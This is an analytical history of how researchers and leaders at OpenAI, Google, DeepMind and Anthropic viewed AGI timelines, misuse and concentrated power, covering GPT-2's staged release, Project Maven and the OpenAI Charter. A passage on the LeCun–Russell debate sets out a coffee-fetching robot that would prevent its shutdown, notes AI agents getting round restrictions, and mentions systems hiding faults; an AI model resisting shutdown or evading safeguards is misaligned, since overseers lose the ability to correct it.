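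In January 2024, just over a year after ChatGPT's release, Irpan revised his AGI forecast again. According to the summary in Best of AI's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)* (2024), he moved the date by which he saw a 10 per cent chance of AGI from 2035 to 2028, but left the 50 per cent date at 2045.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who helped found Google Brain and had moved to the Chinese company Baidu by 2014, compared worrying about the long-term dangers of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought nobody could do much useful work on that problem until people had reached Mars. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) was similarly dismissive, describing the public's obsession with superintelligence as getting "bigger, and dumber".

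Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, responded to the comparison between worrying about advanced AI and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. She said overpopulation is already a problem on Earth, so solving it now would also help any future colony. She had watched four White House symposia at which researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then brought up control, transparency and bias as soon as they described their own work. Amodei did not dispute that superhuman AI might be far off. He wanted researchers to study failures in current systems and look for principles that would still apply later.

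This answered Ng better than a prediction about dates would have, because his argument was partly about what researchers could usefully do. The answer has also held up well. In 2017 Amodei, Legg and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train programs from human judgements instead of a fixed score. People compared two short video clips of the program's behaviour, and a second network learned to predict which they would prefer. OpenAI later used a later version of this method to train ChatGPT. Ng's comparison now looks like a poor estimate of how far off the risks were, but he was right that safety research needed real systems to work on, and much of the research that became useful began with the modest systems of the time.

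Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, said during the group's 2016 Reddit session that he wasn't worried about an "AI apocalypse", as Information Age's *Why AI needs diversity* reported. He was concerned about AI safety and policy, and about the lack of diversity among AI researchers. As the group's leader, answering the public on Google's behalf, he had a reason to be reassuring. But DeepMind had beaten one of the world's best Go players five months earlier and the public was paying attention to AI, so it would have been odd for him to mention safety if he were trying to hide a private expectation of catastrophe.

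### LeCun against the survival instinct

Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's lab, made the best-known case against fearing an AI takeover. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. They wrote that evolution gave humans the drives to survive and dominate, but that AI systems, which engineers build, would have those drives only if someone put them there. They considered weapons and economic disruption more realistic dangers.

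Stuart Russell, whose passage on misalignment appeared in the conference surveys, disputed this in a Facebook discussion, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so even without a survival instinct, its best plan includes preventing that if it can.

LeCun replied that the coffee robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. He thought designers would have to be incredibly foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add more safeguards when they noticed bad behaviour. If a machine did go wrong, he argued, people could build another machine specifically to defeat it.

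Russell and LeCun agreed that evolution was not the only possible source of dangerous behaviour, but disagreed about whether engineers could foresee it or correct it in time. Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people are bad at writing down everything they care about, so a capable machine will exploit whatever they leave out. LeCun expected safety to improve through trial and error, as it had with cars and aircraft. His approach works if early failures are small enough to learn from, but not if a system can hide its faults until it is too powerful to correct.

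Experience since 2019 supports Russell on how the behaviour arises. Some AI agents have got round restrictions to finish a task without being given a survival instinct. Their developers had included safeguards, as LeCun expected, but the safeguards did not always work. Still, developers have found and corrected many such faults without a catastrophe, which is how LeCun thought progress would happen. The most important disagreement is about systems more capable than any that exist now.

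LeCun, the lab leader best known for dismissing fears of AI, also thought that human-level AI would require much more than enlarging existing systems. In a paper published in June 2022, he argued that machines would need to learn a model of how the world works and use it to plan. Language models have since become useful for far more than his criticism suggested, including research mathematics, but they have not given robots an ordinary person's physical competence. LeCun no longer thought human-level AI was necessarily remote, however. A later compilation, *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, quotes him as expecting it to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

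### Present harms first

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research on AI ethics, also objected to the usual debate, but because they were concerned with what AI was already doing to people. In 2018, before Gebru joined Google, she and the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

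In March 2021 Gebru and Mitchell published a paper on large language models with two linguists, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. They called these models "stochastic parrots" because they thought the models string together likely sequences of words without any reference to meaning. They argued that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding, that web text over-represents the opinions of dominant groups, and that companies were collecting too much of it to document what it contained. They added that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change were the least likely to benefit from the models. They wanted researchers to spend more effort choosing and documenting data.

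Jeff Dean criticised a draft of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in December 2020, in the dispute surrounding Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. He said it ignored research on making models more efficient and on reducing bias. His criticism did not address the paper's objection that people misread fluent text. Greater efficiency also does not guarantee lower energy use, because companies may respond by training larger models.

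As of late 2026, the parrot comparison no longer describes the best systems, because they can prove new theorems and not merely repeat plausible phrases. The warnings about misplaced trust, undocumented data and energy have held up better because they didn't depend on the models being weak, and a very capable system can still treat some groups worse than others.

Amodei and Google's ethics researchers worried about some of the same failures. Amodei repeatedly mentioned that Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas, which he attributed partly to training data with too few black faces. To him it was a small, current example of how a system can fail when it encounters something new, and he wanted principles that would also work for an AGI. Gebru and Mitchell thought the insult was reason enough to act, and wanted to know why a company would release such a product and who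 had not been involved in that decision.

### Hinton's longer timeline

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, worked part-time at Google from 2013 to 2023. When he resigned, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away "or even longer", but no longer did. That year he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

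He recalled his earlier estimate after ChatGPT came out. Hindsight bias would have made him remember being right, so his memory of being wrong makes the account easier to believe. He might still have exaggerated how much his view changed, since a sudden change of mind was a good way to explain his warning. The range he gave is close to what conference authors were saying at the time, so at least one of Google's most famous researchers seems to have had about the same timeline as the rest of the field.

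The published dates differed by decades, and the statements were not all about the same thing:

| Who | When | Forecast | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | 50% by 2028 | human-level machine intelligence |
| Altman | 2015 | "probably still decades away" | superhuman machine intelligence |
| Sutskever | 2016 | perhaps "some number of decades" | full human-level AI |
| Irpan | 2020 | 50% by 2045 | almost all economically valuable work |
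| Ngo | 2022 | possibly "within the coming decades" | exceeding people at many important tasks |
| Hinton | before 2023, as he recalled it | 30 to 50 years or longer | AI smarter than people |

Only Legg and Irpan published probabilities that anyone can score against what happens. The other statements would be hard to prove wrong, because "decades" could mean 20 years or 80.

### What an employee said about colleagues

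Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, described his colleagues' opinions in August 2022 in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. About half of the organisation were researchers. Roughly 100 of them worked on making AI more capable, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Hilton had not surveyed anyone, but he had a strong impression that only a minority of employees had joined mainly to reduce existential risk, and that significantly more had joined to reduce risk of some kind or for other principles in OpenAI's Charter.

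He thought capabilities researchers had a wide range of views. Some had long timelines and doubted that anyone could usefully reduce the risk yet. Others supported safety work but considered it outside their expertise, and some looked for ways to help. His account matches what Amodei had told Wiblin five years earlier, and is one of the few from the time that describe ordinary research staff at any of the labs.

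Hilton thought OpenAI's leaders accepted the basic case for concern. In his view, they expected AI to improve more gradually than outside alignment researchers did, were more hopeful about solving alignment through experiments, and worried more about bad actors building and misusing AGI. In the comments, a former employee recalled another common argument at OpenAI, that it would be safer to build AI early, while it was still expensive to scale up, because if researchers held back while computers became faster, somebody might later use all that hardware at once and make a sudden, disruptive leap. But the former employee thought OpenAI had not adequately considered the downsides of speeding up AI development.

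Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft of Hilton's post. Hilton wrote that the views were his own, and he argued that OpenAI should put more effort into alignment, so the review evidently did not remove all criticism. In March 2026 he added a note saying that he no longer held many of the post's opinions and warning that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. The note makes his favourable account of the leaders less reliable, but it has less bearing on his description of rank-and-file researchers, which did not obviously flatter the company.

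### Reasons to speak and reasons not to

A company that wants to recruit ambitious researchers benefits from saying that AGI is within reach. It also benefits from telling the public and regulators that its products are safe. *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging?*, an opinion piece, accuses OpenAI of doing both, while telling investors that safety would not put it at a disadvantage. Readers cannot correct for these incentives by assuming that everyone exaggerated, because an executive might overstate how soon AGI would come and understate how dangerous it was.

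In 2009 Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and did not mention AGI in their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank". The stigma had weakened by 2020, but Irpan described how it could still keep researchers quiet. Even if they all believed that AI safety was urgent, each might say nothing for fear that the others would call them crazy, so nobody would find out that they agreed.

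Irpan raised this as a possibility and did not claim that it described Google. A lab whose researchers had never thought about the subject would have been just as quiet. Legg's remark is better evidence because he was describing people he knew, but those people worked in universities and had chosen to study AGI.

Contracts may also have kept some people quiet. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI then released some former employees from the obligation, but *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) noted that few had publicly confirmed it. The agreement could easily have stopped a former employee from writing that the company was moving too fast, though not from publishing a date for AGI.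 In 2022, a commenter on Hilton's post had already warned readers not to take the lack of such criticism as a sign that nobody had any.

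## What the labs and their staff did about misuse and concentrated power

Between 2018 and 2021, people at OpenAI, Google and DeepMind held back a language model, protested against a military contract, promised to help a rival under certain conditions and, in some cases, left their jobs. Such acts can be better evidence of people's beliefs than statements because they require some sacrifice, but they usually have several possible motives.

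An act is good evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would seldom have done the same thing. Suppose a lab whose leaders feared misuse would withhold a new model 80 per cent of the time, and a lab that only wanted attention would do so 40 per cent of the time. Seeing a lab withhold its model then doubles the odds that its leaders feared misuse. Even odds become two to one, which still leaves one chance in three that the lab only wanted attention.

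### The report on malicious uses

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, three of its 26 authors, worked at OpenAI. Most of the others worked at universities and research institutes, and none listed Google, DeepMind or Facebook as an employer. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier.

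*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. One example was the tailored scam email. Writing a convincing one takes time, so an attacker must choose between a few good emails and many crude ones, and AI could remove that trade-off. The report also predicted attacks with swarms of small drones and the use of AI by authoritarian states for surveillance and propaganda. It deliberately left out the danger of labs racing each other and neglecting safety, so it is evidence of concern about misuse in the near future and not about AGI.

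Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing, share results only with trusted groups, or let customers use a system through a central service without giving them a copy. They also warned against using fear of misuse to justify secrecy when the real motive was commercial.

Contributing to the report required very little of OpenAI and may have helped the young lab gain influence with governments. But a year later, OpenAI had its own model to which the recommendations applied. By then Brundage had joined the company, and he, Clark and Amodei all signed the announcement.

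### Holding back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of that size and kept back the rest, along with the training data. It then released larger versions in stages:

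| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | larger versions could help people produce fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam |
| May | 355 million | 23% | less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | useful applications, little evidence of misuse, and lessons from research partners |
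| November | 1,558 million | 100% | no strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more convincing than the August model's |

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give people time to discuss what labs should publish. It also expected its concerns to grow. In 2024, Jack Clark recalled in his newsletter *Import AI* that when he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2, they also saw the more capable successors that OpenAI could build just by making it larger.

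Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt that stirred up fear and hype. OpenAI had let reporters try the system, and The Next Web quoted the researcher Matt Gardner complaining that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people in AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, even if they did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous.

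OpenAI wanted publicity. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on the day of the announcement, Clark compared the lab to a company that leads its press campaign with the news that its lawn mower leaks a little oil. He thought reporters felt that such flaws got too little coverage, and hoped that offering them one would start a better discussion. The announcement also included a job advertisement, and 25 days later OpenAI announced a new company that could take money from investors. There is no evidence that anyone planned the timing, but a lab about to raise billions of dollars had a reason to make its model seem powerful.

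The most plausible explanation for how OpenAI handled GPT-2 is that its policy staff were sincerely worried, more about later models than about this one, and used the attention to get other labs to think about the problem. A wish for publicity does not explain the nine months after the announcement as well. During that time OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse, gave four research institutions access to the larger models, and irritated the academics it needed to recruit. It then released the full model publicly, which would have been odd if safety had been a pretext for protecting a commercial secret.

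OpenAI found less misuse of GPT-2 than it had feared. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that people on public forums had discussed misusing the model but had shown little technical understanding, and that the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted the discussion. It concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had believed, but acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released the full model.

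OpenAI withheld the model, but by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Clark later suspected that withholding it had led to more copies, because people wanted to prove the lab wrong. He also concluded that he and his colleagues had correctly predicted several kinds of misuse, but had expected them to come sooner and matter more than they did. They had not predicted that people would fill the internet with low-grade text to make money, which he considered the most disruptive use so far.

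OpenAI gave a different account of its staff's beliefs in March 2025, when it wrote that it had been so cautious about GPT-2 because it imagined AGI arriving in a sudden leap, which made it sensible to practise on weak systems. Brundage, who had been among the people closest to the decision and had since left the company, replied that none of the caution depended on that idea (Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). His interview with 80,000 Hours on the day of the announcement supports him. He said there was growing evidence for a "more sort of gradual world", and criticised the view that AI would be unimportant until it suddenly became hugely important. Some of his colleagues may still have expected a leap, which Sutskever had considered possible in 2016.

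OpenAI's motives for the way it released GPT-3 are harder to separate. In 2020 it offered the model through a paid online service, its first commercial product, which OpenAI (2020) described as a way to access its models safely. This was the central service that the 2018 report had suggested. It let OpenAI cut off customers who abused the model, but also charge for access and keep competitors from copying the model. Either concern about misuse or interest in revenue might have been enough to lead OpenAI to this choice.

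### Google's staff and the Pentagon

The protest against Project Maven, Google's contract to analyse drone images for the Pentagon, involved far more people than any decision at OpenAI. In the spring of 2018, Google employees circulated a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed by 4 April (eWeek, *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project*, 2018). The total reached about 4,000 that month, and about a dozen employees resigned (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018).

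Besides letting the contract lapse, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

The signatories objected to this use of AI at least enough to sign a letter their employer would read. They wrote that it was "not acceptable" to build technology for military surveillance that might lead to deaths, in a passage that Common Dreams (2018) reproduced. They also warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, according to an extract in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. They may have made this business argument because they cared about the company's reputation or because they expected it to work on executives.

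Google, which described its part in the work as "non-offensive", said many of the signatories were misinformed. A spokesman said most had signed before the company could explain the project (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*). This might explain some of the early signatures, but not the resignations, which came after the company had defended the contract.

The resignations are the strongest evidence of conviction, but only about 0.3 per cent of signatories resigned. In the 2019 conference survey, 31 per cent of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Maven involved analysing images and most signatories had no need to leave once Google gave way.

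It is also unclear how many signatories worked on AI research. The letter circulated throughout the company, and no published count separates Google Brain researchers from people who worked on advertising or maps. Someone could sign it without having any opinion about AGI. A researcher who feared that China would dominate AI might have refused to sign because they were very worried about concentrated power.

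### The pledge against autonomous weapons

On 18 July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018) published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 individuals and more than 160 organisations, including DeepMind, had signed. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* reported that all three of DeepMind's founders signed as individuals. The signatories agreed that a decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine".

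The founders of DeepMind gave up little by signing. Their company did not make weapons and had reportedly already made a ban on military use a condition of its sale to Google. They also ran little risk of angering Google, which had published its own principles about a month earlier. The condition of sale is better evidence of what they believed, because they asked for it when a buyer could still have refused the deal.

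The pledge also shows that people could fear misuse without fearing an AI takeover. Jeff Dean signed it too, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, though he had said publicly two years earlier that he was not worried about an "AI apocalypse". Legg, who considered AI the greatest risk of the century, signed the same text, so a signature alone does not indicate which view a person held.

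DeepMind's pledge did not bind Google. Google removed its promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). These later decisions show that the pledge required little of Google, which owned the technology, but they do not prove that the founders were insincere when they signed it in 2018.

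### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, about seven months after its founders quarrelled over who would control AGI. The Charter addressed the same danger publicly, with a promise to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But it did not say how much power was too much or name anyone outside OpenAI who could decide. OpenAI wrote that many people inside and outside the organisation had given feedback on the strategy, so employees beyond the founders apparently had some influence on the text, though nobody has published the feedback.

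In the Charter's most unusual promise, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead. It left the details to case-by-case agreements. Keeping the promise would have been an enormous sacrifice, but OpenAI didn't have to act until it decided that a rival had met its conditions, and it made no such decision before ChatGPT.

In the same document, OpenAI committed itself to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, arguing that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This required hiring leading researchers and buying more computing power, which gave other labs a reason to do the same. A founder who sincerely feared a race could still have supported both this commitment and the offer to stand aside if he thought a careful lab had to be near the front to influence anyone. So could a founder who mainly wanted to win, since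 the offer made OpenAI attractive to idealistic recruits. Three months earlier, Brockman had called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool.

Dario Amodei's conduct is stronger evidence that someone took the promise seriously. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that during OpenAI's 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that put preserving this clause first. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. In the passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him.

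Amodei was running one of OpenAI's main competitors by the time this account appeared, and had a strong incentive to look more principled than Altman. But the New Yorker's reporters had more than 200 pages of notes he took while at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew, so the story does not rest entirely on memory. If it is accurate, at least one senior researcher was willing to fight over the clause even though doing so might have driven away a major investor, while others were prepared to let Microsoft restrict it.

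OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) noted.

### Limiting what investors could earn

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company on 11 March 2019. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had decided to grow much faster than its founders had planned. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. An investor would therefore receive:

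payout = the smaller of (their share of the returns) and (100 × their investment)

Someone who invested $10 million would keep any returns up to $1 billion. If their share of the returns came to $10 billion, the non-profit would get the other $9 billion.

TechCrunch reported a common criticism that capping profits at a hundred times the investment limited them in name only. That would be true of an ordinary start-up, since very few investments return that much. But OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and employees. If its leaders believed this, the cap gave away most of what the company might earn and was a serious attempt to stop AGI from making a few shareholders unimaginably rich. They would have given up nothing, though, if they privately thought such success almost impossible, so the cap is poor evidence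 that they believed in AGI.

The change also had a commercial explanation. OpenAI was competing for researchers and computers with some of the richest companies in the world, and a charity could not offer shares. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft owned a significant stake but not a majority. If OpenAI's leaders thought that AGI depended on computing power, as their private emails suggest, then taking AGI seriously was itself a reason to seek investors.

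OpenAI's leaders may have been less sure about how they would make money. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI told employees and investors that it was focusing on new technology instead of commercial products, and hoped to work out how to provide a return "only once we've created safe AGI". It launched its first product about fifteen months later. The leaders may have changed their minds after seeing GPT-3, or the statement may have been more of a reassurance to staff than a plan.

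OpenAI's profit cap limited how much shareholders could earn but did little about control. Whoever sat on the non-profit's board would still decide how to use AGI. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, and Altman said in 2021 that it was "single digits now".

### Two departures from Google

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in early December 2020, after managers told her to withdraw the paper on "stochastic parrots" or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would work out a date to leave if the company did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but she said it had fired her. Google also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues that its efforts to hire and support women and minorities were failing.

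Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, in February 2021. Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and had used a program to search her own work messages for evidence of discrimination. Google said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

Gebru's refusal to withdraw the paper suggests that she cared enough about the harms of large language models, and about researchers' freedom to describe them, to risk a senior position. But the dispute was also about how Google treated black women and who had the right to review research, so she might have resisted just as strongly over a paper on another subject. Jeff Dean criticised the paper's content and also said at the time that it had arrived too late for proper review. If so, the dispute was partly about procedure.

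A dismissal is also Google's decision more than the employee's. The dismissals show that managers were willing to lose two prominent researchers, but not whether they feared the paper's argument, disliked how the two women had criticised the company, or both. In December 2021 Gebru founded an independent research institute and argued that people studying the harms of AI needed to work outside the influence of large technology companies, explicitly objecting to the companies' power over research. Her experience at Google probably strengthened that opinion, so her statement is a less reliable guide to what she thought before the dispute.

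### The group that founded Anthropic

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving with several colleagues to start a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Clark and Chris Olah announced their departures at about the same time. By February 2021 at least ten people had left OpenAI, which had employed about 100 in March 2019. They included Amodei's sister Daniela, Amanda Askell and several researchers who had built GPT-3.

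Anthropic's founders gave few public reasons at the time for leaving OpenAI. When Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021, it described research into making large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand, and did not accuse OpenAI of anything. The founders had good reason to be polite to people in the same small field, and OpenAI had its own reasons to present the split as friendly.

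Dario Amodei has since described the split as a difference of vision. NDTV reported that he left to follow his own principles for developing AI, and that he believed larger models would perform much better. The notes published in 2026 also describe his distrust of Altman and the quarrel over Microsoft's right to block mergers. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the magazine as saying that memos by Amodei and Sutskever recorded "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

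These explanations are compatible, since someone who thought that larger models would soon be very powerful would have cared more about whether the person in charge was trustworthy. But ambition may also have mattered. The founders left jobs under Altman to control their own company, and the public complaints grew more serious as Anthropic became a stronger competitor. The contemporary notes are the best evidence that the distrust was real by 2020, but they cannot show that all ten people left for the same reason.

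Anthropic's founders left OpenAI but went on to train large language models themselves, which suggests that they objected to how OpenAI was developing AI and who was leading it, rather than to building more capable systems. They did show some restraint by not releasing the first version of their chatbot, Claude, in 2022, though Anthropic had trained it that spring. The company explained in 2023 that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. As a new company with no sales team and limited computing power, it might have waited anyway, but being first with a popular chatbot would have been worth a great deal.

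### Those who stayed or signed nothing

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had more than 80,000 employees in spring 2018, so about 95 per cent of them did not sign the Maven letter. Some of them presumably supported the contract. Others may have agreed with the letter but worried about their careers, or may never have seen it. When Google staff wrote a similar letter about the Pentagon in 2026, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about it.

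That letter gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protest, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also made people more afraid of losing their jobs. The drop in signatures therefore doesn't show that opposition fell by three quarters, since employees who still objected may have been less willing to sign.

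Many employees had no decisions to make about misuse or concentrated power. A handful of people at OpenAI chose how to release GPT-2, and a few more negotiated with investors. An engineer who maintained the computers could not withhold a model or rewrite the Charter, and resigning might have meant giving up valuable shares. Foreign staff on the main American visa for skilled workers generally have 60 days to find another employer if they leave. None of these cases involve Facebook AI Research, where staff may have had strong opinions about misuse that they never had to reveal in a dispute.

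Some people also stay at a lab because they are worried. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, though he shared the fear of misuse that he, Clark and Amodei had written about in 2018. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in early 2021, within weeks of the departures to Anthropic. He left in 2024 and then, Nolan reported, accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. His decision to join OpenAI in 2021 therefore does not show that he disagreed with Amodei.

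## Journalists' accounts and later recollections

Journalists can ask people for the reasons they rarely give in full when they sign a petition or leave a job. Karen Hao interviewed dozens of people at OpenAI, and Sebastian Mallaby interviewed DeepMind's chief executive at length. Other accounts come from participants who described a meeting or an argument years later. Most of this material dates from after ChatGPT's release, when it was widely known how well language models worked and many of the people involved had become rivals.

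### Three days inside OpenAI

Hao recalled in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that she spent three days at OpenAI in 2019 and was the first journalist to profile it. Her 2020 article drew on nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts, so she could have interviewed only a minority of the roughly 100 people who worked there. Many insiders insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation.

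Apart from the staff vote, Hao wrote mostly about the gap between OpenAI's ideals and its conduct. She concluded that competitiveness and the need for money had eroded its commitment to openness and collaboration. She also found that the Charter was central to life at the lab. According to The Next Web, Brockman recited it "like scripture", and employees' pay depended on how well they followed it.

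Staff must therefore have known what the Charter said about AGI, racing and concentrated power. But the pay rule makes it harder to tell who believed it, because an engineer who thought AGI was a century away had a financial reason not to draw attention to that view.

Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, told Hao that the lab did not know what AGI would look like or when it would happen. This is consistent with the staff vote, since people can name a date while admitting that they are guessing. It also suggests that OpenAI had no official early date that researchers had to repeat to reporters.

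When Hao's article came out, Altman told employees in an email she later obtained that it was "clearly bad" for the company, but he also called its main point about OpenAI's image and reality "a fair criticism". Historians and courts give extra weight to admissions that harm the speaker's own side, because people seldom invent them. Altman's concession therefore supports Hao's account of how OpenAI behaved, though it has no bearing on what employees thought about AGI.

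### Ninety insiders

Hao interviewed around 260 people for *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, including about 90 current or former OpenAI staff, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. The Nation (2025) reported that OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after the 2020 article, and later withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters.

People who talk to a journalist against their employer's wishes may differ from those who don't, so even ninety interviewees, a large number for a book about one company, may not be representative. If 30 of a lab's 100 employees are unhappy with its direction, and half of them agree to talk but only a tenth of the others do, the journalist will interview 15 unhappy people and 7 contented ones. About two thirds of the interviewees will be unhappy, compared with 30% of the staff. Interviewing more people in the same way would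 not correct this.

Loyalty can distort accounts in the opposite direction. Employees with valuable shares have reason to remember their lab as thoughtful and principled, and OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former employees from criticizing the company. A reporter can compare the two groups' accounts, but cannot know what people who declined to be interviewed would have said.

Hao described three factions at OpenAI: one interested in exploratory research, one in safety, and one in running the lab like a start-up. Intelligibberish (2026), a website that summarised Hao's book, called them "irreconcilable" and described the split just after ChatGPT's sudden success. Altman had already written to staff about rival "tribes" in 2019, before ChatGPT and the later fights over products, so former employees did not imagine the factions in hindsight.

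The factions disagreed about what OpenAI should do, but not necessarily about when AGI would arrive. A researcher who expected it in ten years might have joined the safety faction out of fear, or the start-up faction in the hope of building it first.

Altman, who became chief executive in 2019, argued in an internal vision document quoted by Hao that OpenAI almost certainly had to make rapid technical progress, because it would fail in its mission if an authoritarian government built AGI first and misused it. Musk had used similar reasoning about DeepMind and China. The document shows what argument employees heard from Altman, but not how many of them accepted it. Someone who feared concentrated power could just as easily have concluded that OpenAI itself needed more outside control.

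According to The Nation, Hao's book describes two company retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden figure representing a deceitful superintelligence. In another scene, he assured colleagues that entering the bunker he wanted to build before OpenAI released AGI would be "optional." The bunker conversation took place in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, though readers could easily take it as describing the lab's earlier years.

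Testimony at Musk's trial against OpenAI independently supports the general impression. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who joined the lab in 2017, said that Sutskever used to climb on tables to give impassioned speeches about a future like science fiction, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Achiam also described the lab in 2017 as an extension of a university research group, made up mostly of doctoral students and recent graduates. Some of them were presumably inspired by what Sutskever, a founder, said about AGI, while others may have just enjoyed the speeches and gone back to their experiments.

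Hao told TechCrunch that she had interviewed people "whose voices were shaking from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI". But in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, she recalled an early joke at OpenAI that every employee would give a different answer if asked what AGI was. If the joke was even partly true, staff in the yearly vote were predicting when different things would happen.

After the 2026 trial, Hao said in a press interview that it was good to see much of what she had discovered "being laid out" in court (reposted in Prophecy Update's *Karen Hao*, 2026). The emails and memos help check her sources' memories of the founders, but they are much less useful for checking her account of ordinary staff, who wrote few of them.

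### Hassabis's hope for a single project

Mallaby proposed his book to Hassabis in the week that ChatGPT went viral, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a podcast interview. Hassabis therefore gave his thirty hours of interviews after his lab had just lost its lead to a rival, and he had reason to present himself as someone who had wanted to avoid a race.

Even recent remarks can change when people retell them. In the podcast summary, Hassabis responded to Mallaby's proposal with "This is war" and complained of tanks in his front yard. *Book review*, a detailed online review of *The Infinity Machine*, quotes a passage from the book in which he talks about wartime and tanks on the lawn five months after ChatGPT took off. He may have said it twice, or someone may have moved the remark to an earlier date. The discrepancy hardly matters here, but a similar error in a story about 2015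 would be much harder to notice.

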